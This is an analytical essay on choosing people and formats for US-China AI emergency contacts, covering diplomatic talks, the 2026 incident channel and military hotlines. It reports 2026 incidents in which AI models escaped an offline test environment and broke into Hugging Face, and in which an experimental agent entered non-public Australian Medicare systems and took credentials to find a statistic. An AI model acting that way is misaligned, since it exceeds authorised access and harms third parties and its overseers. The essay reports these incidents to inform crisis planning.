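# Choosing participants and formats for peacetime AI safety contacts between rival states

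## What a contact must be able to do in an AI emergency

Peacetime AI safety contacts are working relationships that people in rival states build before anything has gone wrong with an AI system. They may link diplomats who meet on a schedule, duty officers at either end of a phone line, or scientists who know one another from conferences. These contacts exist so that, if an AI system in one country starts to do serious damage in another, someone on the other side can answer the phone, understand the technical problem and speak for their government within hours. Most of the cases concern the United States and China, which compete to build the most capable models.

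An AI emergency is a fast-moving event in which an AI system causes or threatens serious harm across a border, and whose cause is at first unclear. When a hospital network fails at night, its administrators see much the same thing whether the cause was a foreign intelligence service, a criminal gang, or a commercial AI agent (a program that uses an AI model to take actions, such as running commands on other computers) that had gone far beyond its task. This uncertainty should worry rivals in particular, because they may be slower than friendly governments to consider an innocent explanation. EconoTimes (2026), in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November*, reports Christopher LaRoche's warning in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that Washington and Beijing lack shared criteria for when an incident warrants notice, so one side could mistake a technical event for an attack. Presidents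 Trump and Xi agreed in September 2026 to set up an AI incident channel for such alerts, though neither government has said publicly who would staff it.

Rivals also need each other because, when an AI incident crosses a border, the evidence is in one country and the damage is in the other. Whoever runs the model holds its logs, the records of what it did and when, while those harmed can examine only the damage. After an incident of its own, Australia's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet wrote in its *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* that developers see more of how their models behave than anyone else does. A government can question companies on its own soil and perhaps order them to stop something, but it has to ask for cooperation when the company is abroad.

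### Three tests, and why few people pass them all

A contact is *reachable* if someone answers at any hour, even when relations between the governments are bad. Staying reachable when relations are bad is the hard part, because suspending talks is an easy way for a government to show displeasure.

A contact is *authoritative* if the person can speak for the government or get a decision from it quickly. A duty officer with a minister's private number and standing permission to use it qualifies.

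A contact is *technically fluent* if they can use logs, test results and deployment details (which version was running, with what tools, and on whose machines) to understand and explain what a model did.

Diplomats classify talks by who takes part. Track 1 talks are between serving officials acting for their governments. Track 2 talks are between private experts, often former officials or scientists, who do not speak for governments. Track 1.5 talks include both serving officials and private experts. These labels indicate roughly how much authority the participants have, but little else. A Track 1 delegation may include nobody who has ever read a model's logs, and no track obliges anyone to answer a call at night. For such calls, governments designate a point of contact, a named person or duty desk that the other side is entitled to call on a given subject.

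Finding one person who passes all three tests is difficult because, within each government, the people who understand frontier models (the most capable of their time) are not the people with the power to decide. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* calls this the expertise-authority gap. In Washington, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, has the most model-testing expertise in the government. It is an evaluator, a body that tests AI models for dangerous abilities or behaviour, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and xAI have all agreed to let it examine theirs. But those agreements are voluntary, and CAISI can make recommendations but cannot license a model or hold back its release. The security agencies have more influence and know how to assess an adversary, but they are less skilled at testing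 a model and judging how the conditions of its use affect the risk. In China, many ministries and security services have a stake in the subject, and there is still no clearly empowered evaluator of frontier models.

Asia Society developed the idea to explain why AI talks between the two governments might stall even when their leaders want them, though it acknowledges that mistrust and strategic competition remain fundamental. The gap delays such talks by months, and in an emergency it would delay contact by hours.

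### An invented emergency, with a clock

Suppose hospitals in country B begin to lose their networks at 03:00. The cause is an AI agent that belongs to a company in country A and is running outside its test environment, the closed set of computers where the company meant to keep it. B's technicians can trace the traffic to A but cannot tell whether it is an accident or an attack. B's government needs several answers before it decides how to respond, and probably no single person in A has them all.

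- Did A's government order this? Only someone who speaks for that government can say, and B may want evidence before believing it.
- What is the agent, what was its task, and what tools can it use? The company's engineers know, or can find out from the logs.
- Is it still running, on which machines, and who can switch it off? That is a question for the company's operators, and for any cloud provider whose computers the agent has reached.
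- What has it changed inside the hospitals? The logs give one half of the answer (passwords it took, files it altered, programs it left behind) and B's own technicians the other.
- Would switching it off make things worse, for instance by leaving a half-finished change in a system that runs ward equipment? Engineers from both countries would have to work that out together.

A must be able to make promises and keep them. The most urgent is to stop the agent by a stated time. B will also want A to preserve the logs and hand over the relevant parts, to refrain from exploiting whatever it learns about the hospitals' weak points, and to call back at a fixed hour with whatever it knows by then. Promises with a stated time are especially useful between governments that distrust each other, because B can check whether A kept them. If A's contact says that the traffic will end at 07:00, and it does,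 B learns that the contact can reach whoever controls the agent, though not that the whole incident was an accident. A will probably ask B to hold off any retaliation in the meantime. An engineer cannot give or accept undertakings like these, and a diplomat, who can, does not know whether 07:00 is realistic.

A simple sum compares the people who might take B's call:

time to a useful answer = time to reach + time to understand + time to authorise

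Each term goes with one of the tests. The hours below are invented, and serve only to show how the sum works.

| Who takes the call | Reach | Understand | Authorise | Total hours | Answer arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A diplomat alone | 1 | 10 | 2 | 13 | 16:00 |
| A researcher alone | 1 | 1 | 24 | 26 | 05:00 the next day |
| A duty desk pairing the two | 0.25 | 1 | 3 | 4.25 | 07:15 |

The diplomat knows whom to ask for permission, but spends ten hours finding the company and the right engineers and getting an explanation that a minister can follow. The researcher sees the problem within an hour, but then spends a day looking for an official who will take responsibility for it. The desk has both a diplomat and a researcher on call. A better telephone would do little for either person working alone, because even with an instant connection the diplomat would still need twelve hours and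 the researcher twenty-five.

These figures are invented, and different ones could favour a different arrangement. A diplomat who already had the right engineer's number might cut the ten hours to two and finish in five (1 + 2 + 2), not far behind the desk. Much therefore depends on whether the people with the knowledge and those with the authority can find each other through acquaintances during the emergency, or have to be put on the same rota beforehand. The total also leaves out the time before anyone in A knows what the agent is doing, and the time before B knows whom to ring. The evidence from 2026 suggests that this can be the longest delay.

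### What happened in 2026

Most of the invented case has already happened, apart from the hospitals and the rivalry. In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing internal tests broke out of an offline environment, reached the internet and used a previously unknown software flaw to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Perrigo (2026) reported in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* that OpenAI's staff had not directed this and did not know about it for several days. Booth (2026) wrote in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that Hugging Face went to the local police before it knew whose models were responsible, and that similar behaviour inside a hospital or a power grid could have been much worse.

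Even the developer's first understanding of the event was incomplete. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* reports that the company at first saw the break-in mainly as a security issue. It only later recognised the break-in as a case of models resorting to misaligned strategies, meaning ones their developers did not intend, to solve hard tasks. Anthropic also disclosed in July that its agents had compromised the infrastructure of at least three organisations (Smalley and Greig, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*).

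The case closest to a call between governments involved Australia. In June 2026 OpenAI was training and evaluating an experimental model that lacked the full safeguards of its public products. The company had asked it how much the government spends per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the state of Victoria. The model had trouble finding the figure. It found a way into non-public parts of the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, which holds data on Australia's public health insurance scheme, and searched system information and source code there for the answer. Gibson's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reproduces much of the company's account, including its finding that the model reached no individual patient records. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) apologises for the intrusion and for the company's handling of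 it afterwards. The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026) describes the episode as the first known instance of an AI agent hacking a government website.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) shows how these delays added up in a real case, using emails that the Australian government later tabled in parliament. The agent got in at around four or five in the morning on 19 June. OpenAI's security team had documented the intrusion by 12 August, almost eight weeks later. The company waited another 29 days to tell the government, explaining that it needed time to investigate and wanted to give a full account. At 2.42 am on 10 September it emailed an address that Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, keeps for cybersecurity tip-offs from the public. Staff found the email during a daily check of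 the inbox at 2.12 pm the next day. The agency had a round-the-clock security operations centre, but the email had not been sent there. Staff began to validate the report after the weekend, on Monday, and confirmed the flaw on Tuesday, five days after the email. The news took nine days to reach the Prime Minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute.

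OpenAI's technical account also changed. Its email of 10 September said it had found no evidence of access to credentials, such as passwords and keys. According to the later statement that Gibson reproduces, the model did retrieve credentials, among other things. An official who relied on the email might have seen no need to change any passwords, which is a reason to have a contact who remains available after the first call.

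PM&C judged the timing and method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate and recommended that the government consider mandatory reporting with deadlines. It also found that the government's incident procedures, which had been designed and tested for malicious activity, did not suit a novel event of this kind. Officials were unsure whether the incident was novel, so they were slow to consider its wider implications. Officials in country B would face the same uncertainty while hospitals were down.

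The case is weak evidence of how fast people would move in a real emergency, or between rivals, because Australia is an American ally, the sender was a company, and no harm was in progress when the email arrived. It better supports the narrower claim that an address which accepts messages is not yet a reachable contact. A communication check, a test message that shows whether a point of contact replies and how fast, would have taken little effort and exposed the daily sweep.

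### What people take home from meetings

If finding the right person takes so much time, introducing the right people beforehand seems an easy remedy. This is a common defence of workshops, conferences and Track 2 dialogues. Whatever the discussions achieve, participants leave with each other's phone numbers and some sense of each other, and are more likely to call when something looks wrong. In the invented case, an earlier introduction would cut the diplomat's ten hours to two. Knowing each other may also make people more willing to believe what they are told. An engineer who says that the agent escaped by accident will get a better hearing from someone who has argued with her about test methods for three years than from a stranger.

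One objection is that knowing a counterpart gives nobody the right to call or to answer. A company researcher who rings a foreign official at 03:15 about a misbehaving model is disclosing an employer's secrets to a rival government, and has good reason to talk to a lawyer first. The official cannot treat anything the researcher says as the position of the researcher's government. Personal ties are also lost when people change jobs. In April 2026 the White House pushed out the head of CAISI, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, four days into the job, according to Asia Society. Any foreign counterpart who had relied on him as their American contact would have had to build a new relationship.

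The objection is strong when applied to a contact's authority but weaker when applied to their understanding. At 04:00, a caller could still help B's technicians by telling them which machines to disconnect, even without committing anyone to anything. Evidence on whether people make such calls, and whether anyone answers, has to come from how existing arrangements have worked. Eight formats can be compared: official delegations, military hotlines, dialogues among former officials and policy scholars, meetings of academic scientists, contacts between laboratory researchers, joint work by government evaluators, the round-the-clock desks for nuclear accidents, and the directories and direct lines for cyber incidents.

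## Official delegations: the Geneva talks of 2024 and the Treasury-led talks of 2026

An official delegation is the only format whose members speak for their governments from the start. That should satisfy the test of authority, leaving only the other two tests. The United States and China have tried such Track 1 talks on AI, led by security staff and diplomats in 2024 and by trade negotiators in 2026.

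### Geneva, 14 May 2024

The two governments held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Two officials led the American side: the State Department's acting special envoy for critical and emerging technology, and the senior director for technology and national security at the National Security Council, the White House staff that coordinates foreign and defence policy. The Foreign Ministry's Department of North American and Oceanian Affairs led the Chinese side. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* lists the bodies that came in support: the science ministry, the industry ministry, the internet regulator, and the National Development and Reform Commission, which plans the economy.

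Beijing could have assigned the talks to the Foreign Ministry's arms control department, which deals with some AI questions, or to one of the other agencies that usually do the technical negotiating on AI governance. It chose the department that manages relations with Washington. In Geopolitechs' reading of the two delegations, China seems to have treated the talks mainly as a way to steady the relationship, much as it had treated talks on climate, while the Americans came to discuss misuse and security risks. The public accounts of the meeting fit this reading fairly well.

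The Americans described the Geneva talks as "candid and constructive", and the Chinese called them "in-depth, professional, and constructive", but the meeting ended without a joint statement, a joint project or any new rules. The Americans raised the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese objected strongly to American restrictions on their AI industry, including export controls on advanced chips. China also wanted the United Nations at the centre of AI governance, which the United States would not endorse.

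Both governments said they wanted to continue the Geneva talks but did not do so. AI Safety China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* describes a two-year freeze in direct contact on AI safety after Geneva. The newsletter credits the talks with one later result, the two presidents' agreement in November 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

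One possible reason so little followed from the talks is that the two delegations came with different purposes. The American officials specialised in technology risk, while the Chinese delegates were diplomats who handled the whole US-China relationship and had a complaint about chips to deliver. If this mismatch was the main problem, the remedy is for Beijing to send different people.

Asia Society spreads the blame more evenly. It says the main reason the Geneva channel did not survive the change of American president was that generalists from the diplomatic service and the National Security Council staffed it. Institutions with technical capacity and authority over frontier models should have staffed it instead, but neither country had such institutions.

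The mismatch explains the tone of the day, but China had four technical or economic bodies in the room, so the problem cannot simply have been a lack of people to talk to. Asia Society's account better explains the silence afterwards, but a new president can drop a predecessor's dialogue however well it is staffed. Geopolitechs also describes the Trump administration as lukewarm about AI safety talks and far more interested in chip controls. Still, there is a little evidence for Asia Society's account, since an office with regular technical work seems harder to abolish than an envoy's post. The State Department envoy's post disappeared in the transition, while the government's model-testing body, then called the US AI Safety Institute, continued under a new name, CAISI.

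For emergency contacts, the lack of a joint statement from Geneva matters less than the loss of any acquaintance the two delegations made there. A new president took office eight months later, and the American delegates left with the old administration.

### From Beijing to Washington, May to September 2026

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. On 19 May, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun announced that the two presidents had agreed to start a government dialogue on AI. The White House published no corresponding announcement.

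Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Trump gave the American confirmation in television interviews, and Bessent sounded keener. He told CNBC that the countries would set up a protocol on best practices to keep powerful models from non-state actors. Trump told Fox News that the presidents had talked about guardrails, but that rivals could not easily agree on them: "It does not really work that way too much."

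Bessent expected talks to start within four to eight weeks, according to AI Safety China. The first AI session that the two governments reported took place about eighteen weeks after the Beijing summit, on the weekend before Xi's state visit to Washington in September. The delay fits Asia Society's warning about unprepared bureaucracies, but it could equally be because trade negotiators ran the AI talks and had a stronger reason to meet just before a summit than in July.

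Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the AI discussion as part of consultations on economic and trade issues. Mueller (2026), in *US, Chinese officials talk trade, AI ahead of Xi visit*, quoted Bessent as saying that officials had picked up where they "left off in Beijing". Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that Bessent focused on the incident channel.

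The presidents approved the result that week. The American text is a White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), released late on a Friday night. By Berkowitz's account, it announces a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, which was to meet next by November, and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", the AI incident channel. The White House added that the two sides had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "AI".

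China described the forum in similar but not identical terms. EconoTimes reports that the Foreign Ministry called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", gave it the same subject of risks and benefits, and also expected another exchange in November. On 28 September, Guo said China was ready to keep talking through this dialogue, according to Xinhua's Japanese-language report *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026). He also repeated China's position from Geneva that the United Nations should have the central role in governing AI.

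The difference in names could affect which incidents get reported. The agents that broke into other people's systems in 2026 were doing fairly ordinary jobs, and one had been looking up spending on skin medicines. A duty officer instructed to report "super intelligence incidents" might reasonably wonder whether an agent like that counts, while instructions to report AI incidents would not raise that doubt.

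### What happened in November

On 10 November Bessent gave the fullest public description of the plan so far, in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. According to the Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. They had also agreed on a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents. Bessent said the purpose was to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems".

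EconoTimes noted that China's public summary did not list those areas of work, so it is hard to know how much of the American agenda Beijing had accepted.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Xi told Trump that the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it always stays under human control. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) devotes only that one sentence to AI and does not mention the dialogue or the incident channel. Trump told NBC they had agreed it would be good to have "at least minimum guardrails". Asked what the minimum was, he said they "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

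Bessent was more specific the next day. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that he told CNBC the presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved, and that he counted this among the main achievements of the trip. This is a promise about how each side will use its own weapons, and it does not give either side a contact to call about a runaway commercial agent.

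It is unclear whether the promised November session of the AI dialogue took place. Neither government appears to have announced one or named anyone who attended. On 17 November, with the leaders about to meet, there was still no separate date for it. A week later, Caixin published *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), Gilad Abiri's commentary on what the two countries should discuss next, with a caption that still described the next dialogue as due in November. The session may have been delayed, or officials may have met without publicity. They may also have decided that a brief discussion of AI at the Shenzhen summit was enough, since Bessent had said beforehand that the summit would advance the dialogue.

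The trade talks are a useful comparison. The two governments negotiate tariff cuts through the Board of Trade. 界面新闻's *中美举行中美经贸磋商机制项下贸易理事会首次会议* (2026) reports that the board held its first meeting by video on 13 November, and that the main subjects were tariffs, matching cuts on $30 billion of goods from each side, and farm trade. It does not list AI as a subject, though each side could raise other matters. So the same two governments could hold and publicize a meeting in the same month when they wanted to.

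There is no sign that they have settled the working details of the incident channel either. In September Berkowitz found it unclear which incidents would justify using the channel and what each side would have to tell the other. In mid-November EconoTimes found both points still unclear, along with who would staff the channel and what should happen after an alert. Nothing from Shenzhen answers these questions. Governments do keep some operational details private, such as lists of duty officers. But companies whose models might cross the threshold for using the channel would have to be told what it is, so it would be difficult to keep secret for long.

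### Who has authority, and who has expertise

Between the May and September summits, Asia Society made its argument about the expertise-authority gap, which helps to explain why the agreement that followed was so thin. The argument starts from five jobs a government has to do to deal with another government about frontier AI: test models, judge what the results mean for national security, weigh the effects on industry, handle the diplomacy, and get a political decision. Both countries have agencies for most of these jobs, but no agency in either country does all of them.

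| Job | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Test models | CAISI; the National Nuclear Security Administration for nuclear and radiological risks | Research institutes and technical bodies, without a clearly empowered state evaluator |
| Judge security risks | National Security Agency; the cyber defence agencies; the White House cyber office | Ministries of State Security and Public Security; the armed forces |
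| Weigh effects on industry | Commerce Department; the White House science office | National Development and Reform Commission; the industry and science ministries |
| Handle the diplomacy | State Department; Treasury, for the 2026 talks | Foreign Ministry; Commerce Ministry for trade and export controls |
| Get a political decision | The president, through whichever officials are close to him | Xi, through a few senior party leaders |

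The National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications and protects the US government's own, has the most influence on the American side. Asia Society expects it to insist on helping decide how and when companies release the most capable models. The agency also knows a good deal about AI, but it is an odd choice for early talks with China because its job includes spying on the Chinese government.

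The Office of the National Cyber Director, a White House body, has sought to lead on frontier models and played a large part in drafting a June 2026 executive order on them. The order sets up a classified process for measuring how good a model is at hacking and encourages, but does not require, developers to give the government up to 30 days with a model before release. The office's experience is in defending networks and responding to ransomware, and Asia Society doubts that this prepares it for questions about how models behave.

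The nuclear weapons establishment is a less obvious source of expertise. Since April 2024, the National Nuclear Security Administration and the national laboratories have tested Anthropic's models in a Top Secret setting to see whether they could help someone build a nuclear or radiological weapon. Asia Society describes the agency and the laboratories as the only parts of the US government with an established practice of classified testing. They know a great deal about this one kind of danger but have no general authority over AI companies.

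The State Department's arms control bureau deals with escalation and strategic stability, so State would be the natural choice to lead talks about AI and war. Asia Society thinks State may be the wrong choice for talks about testing and releasing commercial models, because so much money is at stake. Treasury did not traditionally have a major role on AI, and took up the subject because Bessent was already running the trade negotiations.

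China divides these responsibilities differently. Its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, already requires generative AI services to clear a filing and registration system and developers of large language models to provide security assessments. CAISI has no such power over companies. But the Chinese regulator is mainly responsible for online information, public opinion and data, and its experience checking chatbots for forbidden content may not prepare it to deal with an agent that has escaped from its test environment.

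The Foreign Ministry represents China abroad but has neither the rank nor the budget to direct the planning commission, the police or the army. It gets technical advice from outside experts, many of them at Tsinghua University. The armed forces have their own system for tracking commercial AI and passing reports upward. Technical specialists, including members of the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of institutes, can assess models but have no formal power to negotiate.

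For access to Xi, Asia Society singles out Cai Qi, who runs the party's central office and is in effect Xi's chief of staff. Cai also sits on the party commission that oversees the internet regulator, so a warning about an AI threat sent to that regulator is likely to reach the top quickly. A warning sent to the Foreign Ministry would first have to be passed to the security agencies, which could easily add several hours in the invented emergency.

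### Why a leaders' agreement produces a channel

Suppose two presidents agree that their governments should warn each other about serious AI incidents. Somebody must then define which incidents count, which requires people who understand what models can do. The security agencies will want to keep some incidents quiet because reporting them would expose a weakness, and the economic agencies will worry about embarrassing a national company. A senior official has to overrule somebody, and the instructions then have to survive the next reshuffle. If no institution is responsible for getting the agreement through all these offices, it stalls. The result, which Asia Society calls "a channel, not a process", is the presidents' statement and perhaps a telephone line.

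The leaders agreed but the details did not follow, roughly as this account predicted. The account also explains why changing the delegates does not help much by itself, since even a brilliant engineer could not settle an argument between the Commerce Department and the National Security Agency.

But progress would also be slow if the two governments had little interest in an incident channel, or cared more about announcing one than having one. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. Asia Society itself expected anything durable to take at least one to two years, so two months without a published threshold is weak evidence either way. A better test would be a case where both leaders clearly pressed for results and the bureaucracies still failed to produce them, which is not quite what happened in the autumn of 2026.

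Asia Society's argument also concerns a more ambitious arrangement than an emergency contact, a lasting one in which evaluators compare methods, political officials supervise them, and the two countries agree on limited measures to build confidence. An alert line requires neither the power to license models nor a shared theory of which abilities are dangerous. Even a duty desk like the one in the invented case would be useful, and both governments could probably set one up long before they had settled who is in charge of frontier AI.

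In one respect, though, an emergency line is harder to set up than scheduled talks, because the people answering a call at 03:00 cannot take an awkward technical question home and answer it the next month, as delegates can.

Asia Society suggests that chemical, biological and nuclear misuse may be the easiest subject for early technical exchange, because neither country wants such knowledge to spread. AI-enabled hacking is much more sensitive, after reports of Chinese operations against American infrastructure and of Chinese firms training their models on the outputs of American ones. Yet the known incidents of 2026 were computer break-ins, so a working alert line would often be used for the subject that the two governments find hardest to discuss. A dialogue that started with biology would give its members little practice at discussing hacking.

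### AI safety on a trade negotiator's desk

One large advantage of putting the Treasury in charge is Bessent's access to the president. Trump gave him authority over the trade negotiations that the AI dialogue grew out of. His Chinese counterpart in those negotiations, Vice Premier He Lifeng, sits on the Politburo and has allies inside the planning commission. Neither the two officials who led the American side in Geneva nor the Foreign Ministry department on the Chinese side had comparable access.

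The trade talks also come with a schedule of presidential summits, each of which gives officials a deadline and a reason to have something to announce. Bessent said in his November speech that the two presidents had never met so often in a single year, as Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026) reports. They met in May, September and November, with a fourth meeting due in Miami in mid-December. A separate AI dialogue would probably not have brought an incident channel before both presidents within five months.

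However, Asia Society expects Bessent's small Treasury staff to have trouble coordinating all the agencies that will want to take part. In an emergency, a Treasury official might get permission faster than the diplomat in the invented case, but would be no faster at finding out what had happened unless engineers were already on the rota.

Other issues on the trade agenda could also disrupt the AI talks. In the week before Bessent's speech, US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer pressed He Lifeng on a video call about farm purchases, rare earths and other critical minerals, and China complained about American trade restrictions. Sedensky (2026) also reports, in *Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent calls for more balanced US-China trade ties*, that the tariff truce expires in January. If it collapses, the officials who would have to cancel meetings in protest are the same ones supposed to be building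 the incident channel.

Chips are the sharpest case. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen summit, the Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese firms can rent computing power. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) lists AI chips and export controls among the disputes that the leaders left unresolved. The summit still went ahead, and Xi called for closer communication on AI safety. That is mildly encouraging, since it shows that new chip controls need not end all talk of AI risk. But it is a weak test of the incident channel, because a president who wants a summit has more reason than a ministry to overlook a provocation.

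A quarrel over chips was probably unavoidable, since the Chinese delegation had also raised them in Geneva, when diplomats ran the talks. In the trade talks, unlike in Geneva, the negotiators can offer concessions. This raises the possibility of a bargain in which the United States relaxes its chip controls and China cooperates on safety.

The case for a bargain is that safety talks have so far offered Beijing rather little. Beijing has openly asked for chip relief, and it may assign better people to the talks if it is getting something it wants. A package would also give He Lifeng a reason to use his own influence to support the incident channel, which he would otherwise have to defend to colleagues as a favour to the Americans.

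The case against is stronger, at least for emergency contacts. Both countries gain from a warning that an escaped agent is not an attack, so neither should need a concession in return for giving one. A bargain would also make the line easier to lose. If China agreed to answer the phone in return for chips, the next round of chip controls would give it a justification for not answering, quite possibly when relations were worst, which is when the line is meant to be used.

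Allowing China more chips might also increase the risk. Bessent told CNBC that the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were already using in cyberattacks was for American laboratories to keep their lead. Someone who holds that view will not ease chip controls in exchange for a hotline. He added that China could buy Nvidia's H200, the company's second-tier AI chip, under licence, but had ordered few because it was building its own. If he is right, easing controls on chips at that level would win few concessions from China. However, he has an interest in saying so, and his account doesn't show how much China would concede for better chips.

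Each side suspects the other of using safety as a cover for other aims. When Chinese researchers argue that nobody can assess a model properly without access to it, people in Washington can easily take this as a request for American technology. On the Chinese side, according to a summary by AI Safety China, Cai Cuihong of Fudan University supports exchanges on incident reporting and crisis communication but warns against letting AI security become an excuse for restricting open-source models, cloud services and scientific exchange. She also says China would not accept a risk framework defined by the United States alone. An incident channel run by the same officials who negotiate export controls does nothing to ease either suspicion.

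A workable compromise would be for the trade negotiators to win approval for the channel and then hand its operation to somebody else. Bessent's access is most valuable for getting the two presidents to agree. After that, the daily work is writing procedures, keeping a rota and sending communication checks, which a finance minister's office is not especially suited to do. Nothing public indicates that either government plans such a handover.

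### What the incident channel still lacks

Christian Ruhl had already proposed a US-China hotline for AI incidents in 2024, when the governments' only formal contact on AI was the Geneva dialogue. The September agreement gives the idea both presidents' approval but does little to resolve the hard part, which is how the line would work during an incident.

According to EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche objects in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the two governments have neither criteria for giving notice nor a common understanding of how to respond. He uses the Cold War contacts between Washington and Moscow as an example of crisis communication. The lack of a common understanding of how to respond has had less attention than the missing criteria, and may be worse. In the invented emergency, country B would want to know whether a warning from A obliges it to do anything, such as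 delaying retaliation until the time A has promised to call back. If A believes that a prompt warning earns it some patience, but B treats the warning as a confession, the call could make matters worse.

The 2026 incidents show why a threshold for warnings is hard to set in practice. If the threshold were physical harm or deaths, neither the Hugging Face break-in nor the Medicare intrusion would have qualified, although a rival government might well have suspected an attack had it been the victim. If any unauthorised access by an AI agent qualified, the desk could be dealing with trivial cases every week, and the sender would be revealing its companies' failures to a competitor. A better rule would require a warning whenever an AI agent from one country has entered systems in the other that the government there could take for the target of an attack. This would cover a hospital network or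 a ministry but not a defaced hobby website. It would also force each government to tell the other, at least roughly, which systems it is most nervous about, which neither will like doing.

Even a perfect threshold would help only once the sending government knew about an incident. The Hugging Face and Medicare cases both began with delays at OpenAI itself. The June executive order, as Asia Society describes it, deals with testing models before release rather than requiring companies to report an escaped agent the same night. Without some such requirement, an American official could answer a Chinese call at once and, in good faith, deny an incident that was already under way. The line's main use is to persuade a suspicious rival that something was an accident, so a sincere denial that proves false by morning may be the most damaging message it could carry.

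Abiri argues in Caixin that an alert system is also limited because it only starts to work after something has gone wrong. He wants the governments to move on to what developers must do before they release a powerful system. Bessent's plan to exchange testing practices has a similar focus. The two subjects may support each other more than Abiri suggests, because people who have spent a year comparing test methods would already have some of the vocabulary needed for an alert. The danger is that officials spend 2027 debating release standards, the larger subject, while the incident channel still has no desk.

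Xiao Qian, of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, considers a sweeping agreement unrealistic and prefers narrow projects on shared risks, according to AI Safety China. Her suggestions include scenario exercises, which the two countries could run jointly or in parallel, and a common set of terms. On the American side, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution has suggested starting by sharing limited, non-sensitive technical information, though he expects distrust to get in the way.

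A parallel exercise would suit the current situation well. Each government would work through the same hypothetical incident with its own agencies, then tell the other only how long it took to find someone who could answer. Neither would have to reveal a model's weaknesses or settle who is in charge of AI policy. Bessent and He Lifeng could agree on something of that size at the Miami meeting in mid-December, if discussing tariffs leaves them time.

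## Military hotlines between Washington and Beijing

The American and Chinese presidents have had a direct phone line since 1998, and the two defence ministries have had one since 2008. In crises, the governments have mostly not answered each other on these lines. The reason matters for choosing AI contacts because different causes need different remedies. Engineers can repair a broken line, and a government can authorise a duty officer to speak, but neither step helps when a leader has decided not to respond.

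### How the Defense Telephone Link works

Pentagon officials announced the Defense Telephone Link on 29 February 2008, after years of talks, according to Patterson's *Hotline to Link U.S.-Chinese Militaries*. Defense Secretary Robert Gates tested it that April with a brief call to General Liang Guanglie, whom he congratulated on becoming defence minister (Baker, 2008, *Gates Tests Phone Connection with China*).

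The link is really a procedure for arranging a telephone call. The rules for a crisis come from an annex that the two ministries agreed in September 2015, the Department of Defense's *Military Crisis Notification Mechanism for Use of the Defense Telephone Link* (2015):

1. One ministry sends the other a written proposal that names the official who wants to talk, the official wanted at the other end, the reason and a time. Normally it gives 48 hours' notice, but in a crisis it need not give any.
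2. The other ministry should reply in writing, yes or no, within 24 hours.
3. If the official requested is unavailable, either side may offer a substitute, including somebody more junior.
4. The two officials should speak within 48 hours of the proposal if possible.

These rules are voluntary, and they allow 24 hours for a reply even in a crisis. If country B used them when its hospitals began to fail, country A could take 24 hours to reply and another 24 to hold the call without breaking any of them. In the hypothetical case, the researcher working alone had a useful answer after 26 hours.

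It is also unclear who would see the proposal first. In an interview with Mishra (2024), in *China*, Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, described how the Chinese side handles messages. Defence messages reportedly go to a telecommunications directorate in Zhongnanhai, the leadership's compound in Beijing, and the directorate decides which military office should receive them. Zhao places the directorate under the party's central office, which Cai Qi runs. If he is right, a message arrives close to Xi, and the lack of a reply is unlikely to mean that a junior office has lost it.

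The Chinese staff who answer the hotline can do very little. David Sedney, who negotiated the link for the Pentagon, said in Fortune's *U.S. military called China on a crisis hotline* (2023) that they picked up American test calls and thanked the callers for holiday greetings. When the Americans raised anything more sensitive, he said, the staff promised to check with their leaders, but "Nothing would happen."

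The defence link between Washington and Beijing passed simple tests but still failed when it was needed, so passing such tests does not show that a link will work in a crisis. A harder test would require a response that staff need permission to give, such as a named officer's reply to a practice incident by a set time.

### April 2001, August 2022 and February 2023

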